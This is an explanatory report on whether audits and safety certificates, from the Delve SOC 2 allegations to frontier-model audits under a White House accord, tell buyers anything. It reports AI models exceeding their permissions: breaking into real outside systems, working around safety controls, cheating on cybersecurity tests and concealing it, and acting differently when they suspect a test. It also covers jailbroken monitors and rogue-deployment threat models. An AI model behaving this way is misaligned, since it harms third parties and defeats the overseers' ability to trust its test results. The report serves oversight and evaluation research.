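DeepDelver also says that, during the sales call, Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 for SOC 2, a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the whole fee had gone to the specialists, they would have earned $30 an hour. As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, the fee looks too low to pay for the work. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan.

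### Delve's answer and what followed

Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve also said that only independent, licensed auditors issued the final reports, as jcmunera notes in *Too Sassy for Compliance*. One of the audit firms that DeepDelver named has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

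Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, replied at greater length in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He called the posts a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses and stolen the files. If that is true, it might explain the writer's motives, but not what was in the reports.

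Kaushik also apologized, saying that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to." He offered every active customer a free new audit and penetration test, removed some audit firms from Delve's network, and halted all automation involved in the audit process. These steps are not an admission, since a company might take them to calm its customers even if the original audits were sound.

He defended Delve's AI by pointing out that, even by DeepDelver's account, it had automated 70% of a customer's security questionnaire. But that figure counts every question the software answered, correctly or not, and DeepDelver complained that many of the answers were false because the software took them from ready-made policies describing measures the company had never adopted.

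Y Combinator, the start-up program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory and asked its founders to leave around April 3, 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026). In a leaked message, the program's head reportedly said that trust had broken down. By then, critics had also accused Delve of passing off another Y Combinator company's software as its own. Kaushik replied that the software's open-source license allowed commercial use and Delve had substantially rebuilt it. Y Combinator may have acted on that accusation, so the removal is weak evidence about whether the audits were genuine. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed. A lawsuit might force the auditors to produce their working papers, but filing one does not prove the allegations.

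### How customers found out

DeepDelver's account suggests that some buyers had noticed a problem before the leak. Many large companies accepted the SOC 2 report without looking at it. Others asked DeepDelver's employer for its penetration test or latest risk assessment, and it had nothing genuine to show them, so it lost several sales. These buyers protected themselves by asking for the work behind the certificate, but they had no particular reason to warn anyone else. DeepDelver's employer had a strong reason to stay quiet, since it was using the report to win business. "We kept our mouths shut," DeepDelver writes of the false questionnaire answers.

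Soon after the allegations became public, Lovable and two other companies announced that they were switching from Delve to rival platforms, according to Inc. A reporter contacted all 11 customers named in the post, and none of the handful who replied stood by Delve, according to Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve*. The customers may have been protecting their own reputations, whether or not they believed the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be liable.

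Within hours of the news, another customer, Scape, told its clients that its security measures "exist and operate independently of Delve" (*Our response to the Delve compliance report*, 2026). That may well be true, but if the allegations are also true, a company with poor security could have held the same report as Scape, so Scape's clients had to rely on Scape's word, which the report was supposed to make unnecessary.

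### Two documents on a buyer's desk

Suppose a hospital is considering software to screen applicants for nursing jobs. The vendor provides a bias audit with an impact ratio of 0.95, which an honest auditor calculated correctly, and a SOC 2 report from an auditor who tested nothing. Both documents name an auditor, contain tables of results and report no serious problems.

The bias audit is accurate, but it does not measure whether the software picks good nurses. A careful reader could work this out from the audit's description of what it covered. The SOC 2 report covers something the hospital does need to know, whether applicants' personal data are safe, but even a careful reader could not tell from it that the auditor had skipped the tests. A buyer normally sees one report, and the repeated findings in the Delve files became visible only when someone compared hundreds.

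Empty reports also make honest ones less valuable. Suppose 80% of software companies protect data adequately, and a real audit passes 95% of those companies and 20% of the others. If every company has a real audit, 95% of the certified companies protect data adequately. If half the companies instead use an auditor who passes everyone, the figure falls to 87%, not much better than the 80% a buyer could expect without a certificate. It falls further if companies with poor security are more likely to choose the lenient auditor. Companies that pay for real audits then have the same problem as Akerlof's owners of sound cars, because buyers cannot tell them from companies with empty reports.

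## Can the buyer of a frontier model check a safety claim?

The buyer of a frontier model can run some safety tests itself, whereas the reader of a SOC 2 report cannot tell whether the auditor ran the tests. Developers describe their own tests in a system card, a report published with a new model. Anthropic, a leading developer, published a *System Card* (2026) of over 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, but Fable has more safeguards and is open to anyone, while Mythos is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. A buyer could repeat some of them in an afternoon, but others require scarce experts or a version of the model that is not for sale.

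### Four kinds of claim

A jailbreak, in the table below, is a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and sandbagging is deliberately doing badly at a task.

| Safety claim | Wording in the system card | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | Undesirable responses "somewhat more often than recent Claude models" | Send harmful requests and read the answers |
| The safeguards resist deliberate misuse | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" | Hire people to attack the model |
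| The model lacks a dangerous capability | The model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" for help with novel biological or chemical weapons | Very little |
| The model behaves well when unobserved | Monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" | Review records of its own use |

Refusals are the easiest to check, and here Anthropic reported a result that does not flatter its product.

Dangerous capabilities are much harder for a buyer to check. Experts generally ran the weapons tests on an early version of the model without its safeguards against harmful answers. A customer who ran the same tests on Fable would mostly be measuring the safeguards, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model knows the answer. Even experts with the right access disagreed. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0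 on a scale of 0 to 4.

Evidence about how a model behaves when unobserved has to come from observing it. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model working around safety controls to finish a task. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, but an organization that generates ten million responses a year could still have several hundred such cases.

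### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

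*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three in statistics, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million requests. If one of those trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in a million.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a trial in which the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000 costs 16 cents.

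| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would mean in a million requests | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $48 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $480 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | $48,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | $480,000 |

A large company could afford even the number of trials in the last row if each trial were a short question. But customers increasingly use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If an agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 during a task, each trial costs $12, and three million trials cost $36 million.

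Someone also has to recognize the failures. If reviewers notice only half of them, the tester needs twice as many trials for the same bound. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed a serious failure. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of hacking tests, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth break-in. Staff found those records only while preparing files for METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that an initial filter had flagged, so the search depended partly on the reliability of the product under investigation.

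### New users and deliberate attackers

The rule of three also assumes that future requests will resemble the trials. Suppose a model passes three million trials based on this year's requests, and next year the buyer opens its service to teenagers. If teenagers send one request in a hundred and the model fails on one in a thousand of those, the overall failure rate is at least one in 100,000, ten times the bound of one in a million.

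Trials may also be less independent than they look. A tester can produce three million prompts by changing the names and dates in 1,000 templates. If the model passes or fails every version of a template together, the tester has only 1,000 trials and a bound of 0.3%. Strictly, the count also starts again with each new model, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks after it published the system card for 5.1.

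If one phrasing in a million gets past a filter, an ordinary user will almost never hit on it, but an attacker can search for it and, once it is found, use it every time and share it with others. Testers therefore measure how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works as a general way around a model's rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

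That is a large improvement, but a buyer learns only how long one team took. Anthropic says its safeguards are the reason it can offer Fable 5.2 to all users, so the decision to sell the model depends on a claim that a more patient attacker could disprove.

### Models that suspect a test

A further problem with alignment claims is that a model may behave differently in a test than in real work. It may recognize or suspect that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. Frontier models usually write out some reasoning before they act, and testers can read it for signs of this awareness.

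UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

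In the worst case, a model's ability to recognize tests would make most of the trials worthless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects a test in 96% of trials. Only 40 out of 1,000 trials can then reveal the misbehavior. The chance that all 40 are clean is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so the model will probably pass. The tester may think that 1,000 clean trials support an upper bound of 0.3% on the misbehavior rate, when the 40 useful trials support a bound of 7.5%.

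The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved this way. A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A blog post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, highlights a more direct measurement in the Mythos 5.2 system card. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether the model had treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the records from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But as cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. This kind of measurement also requires access to the model's internals, which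 nearly all customers lack.

A model's written reasoning may also become a poorer guide to its actual reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down may also be able to infer that it is being tested without writing that down either.

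A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and its safeguards off. The model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models and recommend treating such behavior as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

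Newer Claude models behaved better in these recreations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of the test. If two organizations with privileged access cannot agree, a customer is unlikely to find the answer by comparing the scores of an old and a new model.

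### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety benchmark can also mislead buyers by measuring something other than safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and co-authors, examined whether safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. The researchers collected many language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models. This combination accounted for about three quarters of the variation, so they treated it as a measure of general capability and calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with it.

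Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank models in the same order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS score just by building a more capable model. Other benchmarks followed capability much less closely, and on tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models tended to look less safe.

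A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may really be more truthful, and a customer benefits from that whatever the cause. The correlation will also be higher in a sample that ranges from weak to strong models than in one limited to the few frontier models a large buyer would consider. By the same arithmetic as in the hiring example, a correlation of 0.8 among all models falls to about 0.48 among the most capable tenth.

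Researchers have since tried to measure safety separately from capability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and others, uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then tests whether the model will assert something else under pressure, so ignorance does not count as dishonesty. Ren and others found that more capable models knew more but were not more honest. Anthropic includes MASK in its tests, and its system card describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, although Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most tests of ability. Safety results can evidently get worse while capability improves, at least on a test designed to detect this.

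### Do the results support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2025 that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support the companies' claims. The companies published test results that often looked high, but usually did not explain why those results meant the model was safe, especially for biological and cyber risks. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies failed to bring out their models' full abilities in testing, and shared too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

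Some of Anthropic's more recent conclusions are visibly linked to the results. When testing whether a model can help with known biological weapons, the company considers a score above 0.80 on two long tasks notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, and Anthropic applied the safeguards it uses for models that may have this capability.

The conclusion about novel weapons depends more on judgment. In one defensive exercise, teams used the model to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists from that of plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts, citing weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment and few new ideas. Anthropic may be right, but another reader could treat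 the same exercise as a warning.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, makes a similar criticism of the next one. He calls Anthropic's threshold decisions "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have changed the biology decision. But he thinks most of the decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

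His main objection is to Anthropic's conclusion that its models are not dangerously speeding up research, including research on AI itself. One reason the company gave in September was that it saw no sustained doubling of its AI progress attributable to AI. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A buyer cannot measure the pace of research inside another company, so it has to choose between the two accounts.

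Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its reasoning easier to challenge by dividing its case on misalignment into numbered claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely." Four others support it, drawing on earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the current models' training, and alignment tests. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognize they are being tested more often than the company believes. If they do, the alignment tests are weaker evidence, but the other three supporting claims could still hold.

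### What outsiders have found

Exposing a common failure takes far fewer trials than ruling out a rare one. AISI needed only 43 runs to find that Mythos 5 often exceeded its instructions. It did so in nine of them, which suggests a true rate of between about 11% and 35% for that test, a hacking exercise with the usual safeguards off. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a separate AISI study, all five frontier models tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when questioned.

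Such discoveries can change a developer's claims. After the incidents in cybersecurity tests became public, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low." Comparing companies by the number of failures they publish can mislead a buyer, because a developer that searches 481 million records will find more failures than one that searches none.

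METR has had some of the deepest outside access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, it studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes what METR researcher David Rein found while working inside Anthropic: agents had broad permissions, some computing jobs ran outside the monitoring system, and the AI monitors were easy to jailbreak. But the models were too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage yet.

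No customer could have discovered this, but the study is a limited guide for buyers. It covered one month and examined developers' own use of agents, whereas a bank or hospital uses the model in a different setting. Anthropic has since released several more capable models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, so the evidence is being updated, but each round covers models that developers may soon replace.

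METR's access also varies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions, but readers have only METR's word for this. METR expected better terms in future. It discloses that companies it has assessed have also given it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs this access has some reason to stay on good terms with those companies.

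Government testers have different constraints. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident to improve its own security, and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. Anthropic published the Mythos 5.1 system card during the pause. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers, so a customer cannot assume that every model on sale has met a government standard. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for several kinds of misuse, but there too the developer publishes the account.

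### What a large customer can test

Large customers have evidence that outside testers usually lack, because they keep records of real use. Suppose a hospital group uses Fable to draft discharge letters. Clinicians could check 3,000 past letters for invented drug doses, and if they found none, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%. At five minutes a letter, this would take 250 hours. Evaluation awareness would be less of a concern than in an artificial test, because the model wrote the letters during real work.

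A hospital that has not yet bought the model has no such records, but it could create them by having the model draft letters for current patients while doctors keep writing their own. Mass General Brigham did something similar when it ran the sepsis model without showing anyone its scores. The hospital should repeat this after each update and whenever it allows the model to do more, such as order tests.

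These checks work better for claims about ordinary errors and refusals than for claims about misalignment. A doctor who reads a letter written by the model can spot an invented dose, but if the model had deliberately done worse work than it could, the doctor would see only a mediocre letter.

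## Are unverified safety certificates already reaching buyers of frontier models?

A buyer who cannot test a model for misalignment can ask somebody else to vouch for it. Developers publish results from their own tests, but customers "simply have to trust" what developers say about those results, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers. In January 2026, he predicted that large customers, insurers and investors would start demanding such audits. An insurer might, for example, refuse to cover a company that runs its main operations on an unaudited model.

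### What buyers ask for

There is little evidence of how much buyers care about safety. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, companies that had switched models gave "security and safety" as a reason about as often as price or performance. That reason could refer to anything from leaked customer records to help with a biological weapon, and a company gives up nothing by saying so. Government buyers mostly ask for documents. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying language models to request an acceptable-use policy and a model or system card, both of which the developer writes. The guidance was meant to keep political bias out of government AI and did not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

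Nobody appears to have measured how much more a company would pay for a safer frontier model. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people used accuracy labels to pick better systems, but they had a reason to care about accuracy because they kept the coins they earned from correct answers. A bank earns nothing extra from using a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon.

The best-known public rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A panel of experts grades developers on areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful systems. Developers do not pay for their grades, so the panel loses no fees by grading strictly. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent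 an existential catastrophe.

There seems to be no research on whether these grades affect purchases. Anthropic and OpenAI sell a great deal, but they also make some of the most capable models, so we can't tell from their sales whether a C+ influenced buyers. A researcher could test this by showing the grades to a random half of a group of purchasing managers and comparing the two halves' choices. The index would still be of limited use to many buyers because it grades companies, so it can't help them choose between two models from the same developer.

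### When strangers bear the harm

A model can harm people who had no part in buying it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot use its AI's autonomy as an excuse. A customer's agent could do similar damage to a third party, and the customer would then want to show that it chose the model carefully.

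Suppose a bank's agent has a 1% chance each year of breaking into another company's systems and causing $100 million of damage. The bank would pay $10 million of this, or $2 million if it could show a certificate, and outsiders would bear the rest. A model with an empty certificate costs $10,000 a year more than one with none. A model that has passed a thorough audit costs $200,000 more, but its chance of a break-in is 0.5%, because the developer had to fix what the auditor found.

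| Model | Extra price | Expected damage, paid by the bank | Expected damage, borne by outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | $0 | $100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Empty certificate | $10,000 | $20,000 | $980,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Thorough audit | $200,000 | $10,000 | $490,000 | $700,000 |

The thorough audit is best for everyone as a group, but it costs the bank $210,000 a year, counting both price and damage. The empty certificate costs the bank $30,000, so the bank buys that one, even if it knows the certificate is empty. If the bank had to pay the full $100 million whatever certificate it held, it would choose the thorough audit.

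The example assumes that a court would give the bank as much credit for an empty certificate as for a real one, but a judge who asked what the auditor had tested might give the bank none. Nobody can yet be sure how courts will treat such cases. Duball notes that liability is hard to assess without concrete rules, and that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims." The bank would also want an audit that can detect failures that would hurt the bank first, such as an agent deleting its records.

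### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, published in December 2023. A company that wants the certificate must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. The standard also lists 38 controls, and the company can leave out any it justifies as irrelevant. An outside certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and checks that the company follows its own procedures.

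The certifier does not have to test the model, and the standard sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose two developers test each new model with harmful requests, record the results and have a named executive approve the release. One developer's model gives dangerous help once in 100 requests and the other's once in 100,000. Both developers can hold the certificate if each has followed its procedure and can defend its decision to release the model.

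A developer with no procedure at all would fail, so buyers do learn something useful from the certificate, namely that somebody at the company has the job of dealing with an incident. But they can easily read more into it. Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025 as a "certification for responsible AI," which sounds like a judgment about the AI. Google's cloud business also holds one.

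### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what a product does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote it for AI agents and has promoted it as a kind of SOC 2 for them. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Testers check the policies of the company seeking certification, and also try to make its agent leak data, invent answers, misuse its tools or ignore its rules.

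AIUC also insures agents that meet the standard, so it may have to pay for the damage if it certifies a bad one. The fire insurers who backed Underwriters Laboratories had a similar incentive. AIUC also has a reason to let agents pass, because it wants to sell policies, but the risk of claims should limit its leniency. Kahn reports that AIUC has donated to AVERI, and Brundage said the company saw the value of audits in checking compliance with "the standards that they're writing."

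An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, so if a policy pays at most $50 million, an accident that costs $10 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs $50 million. Insurance therefore gives AIUC a good reason to catch common failures that produce many claims, such as a customer-service agent promising refunds it shouldn't, but much less reason to look for flaws that could cause a rare catastrophe. A victim's losses may also not be covered at all.

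The certificate also covers only a particular agent, usually one that another company has built on a frontier model. A hospital that buys a certified scheduling agent learns little from the certificate about how the underlying model would behave with access to patients' prescriptions.

In 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body, announced an offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. It includes new tests every quarter, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. The combination adds tests of behavior, which SOC 2 lacks. Quarterly tests are frequent for an audit, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than a quarter after 5.1, so an agent could switch to a new model and run on it for weeks before anyone retested the agent.

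### The White House accord

The most prominent promise of outside checks came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, but later statements name SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services supply frontier models to many businesses, did not sign.

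The accord is two pages long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four things each company promised to have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
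- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories said that these measures would give customers and the public confidence that the technology "is operating as intended." That is much more than an auditor would have established. A company might intend its filter to stop 60% of requests for help with a weapon. If the filter does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. Under the accord, the auditor's findings also go to the board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to show them to customers.

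Trump called the accord "morally binding." Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories did accept that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that falsely told customers it had complied might face a deception case from the FTC, which has pursued smaller AI companies for false claims. But Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models.

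The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment | What each company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
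| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, what to let them see and when they finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls arrive |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What evidence the committee considers |

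A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract. It must hire the auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work without a settled standard to audit against. If the company asks the auditor to help write one, the auditor will later be judging its own work. No date is set for finishing an audit, so the board committee could meet in January to review compliance before the auditor has found anything. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold that meeting, so missing the date might not break the promise.

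These may only be first steps. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was "a start," and a company could hardly complete a serious audit within three months of signing it.

### The auditors' objections

Some of the accord's sharpest critics sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI. She objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

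Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm for a narrow assessment and gets a favorable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although the largest risks were outside its scope. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, explain their methods and submit their work to independent review. She also warns against making audits too expensive for small developers.

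An executive at A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't." As with Akerlof's used cars, a firm that spends six months on an audit will lose business to one that spends a week if the accord accepts both audits and customers cannot tell them apart.

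Both firms stand to gain from the rules they want. Fortune, which published Desai's article, discloses that Schellman sells the services she discusses, and Schellman also issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A rule that only accredited firms may audit frontier developers would bring such firms work and might exclude nonprofits that know more about the models. Desai says that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Whatever her motives, anyone can check her main complaint by looking for a definition in the two pages.

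It would be hard to write a rule for evaluators that everybody accepts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. A rule about money would not satisfy people who distrust an evaluator's beliefs. The expertise evaluators need also keeps changing, since AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

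### Who has been hired

Ten days before the accord was signed, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* that Anthropic had chosen Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds METR and SecureBio, and mentions early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. A METR team is getting access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments.

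Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see the unpublished material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. If that works, customers get an informed opinion about material they cannot examine themselves.

Anthropic also goes further than the accord by defining independence: evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit for that rule because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but a consultancy that helps its clients adopt Claude has a reason to hope that Claude is safe. METR has no consulting business to protect, though it relies on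 developers for access to their models.

None of the other five signatories appears to have named an auditor by early December. They still had several weeks to do so, and some may have hired one without announcing it. The accord doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. A paper published with AVERI's launch proposes four levels of assurance, and Kahn describes the lowest as limited outside testing of the kind that developers already buy. A company could apparently keep its promise by calling that testing an audit.

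### Conditions or cases?

The evidence so far shows that empty certificates for frontier models could spread, but nobody seems to have documented one at a frontier developer. An example would be an auditor vouching for a safeguard without testing it, or finding a serious fault and agreeing to leave it out of the report. The allegations against Delve come closest, but they are unproven and concern reports about data security at companies that mostly use other developers' models.

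The July 2026 incidents are not cases of this either. Claude models broke into outside systems a year and a half after Anthropic received its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate was never a guarantee against that. A customer who treated it as one was mistaken, though the phrase "responsible AI" may have encouraged the mistake.

It is also unclear whether an empty certificate would win a frontier developer many customers. TRUSTe's seal spread because it increased websites' sales, but there is no good evidence that buyers of frontier models reward any safety certificate, sound or empty. Developers may still want one for other reasons, such as satisfying the White House, their insurers or a future court. Certificates could then become common without changing what buyers choose.

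Six developers are too few for a comparison like Edelman's between websites with and without the seal. Researchers will instead have to compare each audit report with what later went wrong. METR's published assessments will allow this for Anthropic. If another company's audit report goes only to its board, outsiders won't be able to make this comparison.

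## What would make a safety certificate informative?

Customers learn something from an audit of a frontier model only if a worse model would have received a worse report. Under the White House accord, the developer hires the auditor and decides what to show it, and a careless auditor risks little beyond its reputation. An August article in Fortune (2026) points out that outsiders have no independent way to tell companies with excellent safety from those with mediocre practices. Four other arrangements might give them one:

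| Design | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor can see | Who loses if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a list the government has approved | The developer | Unredacted records, staff and systems | The verifier, which may lose its license |
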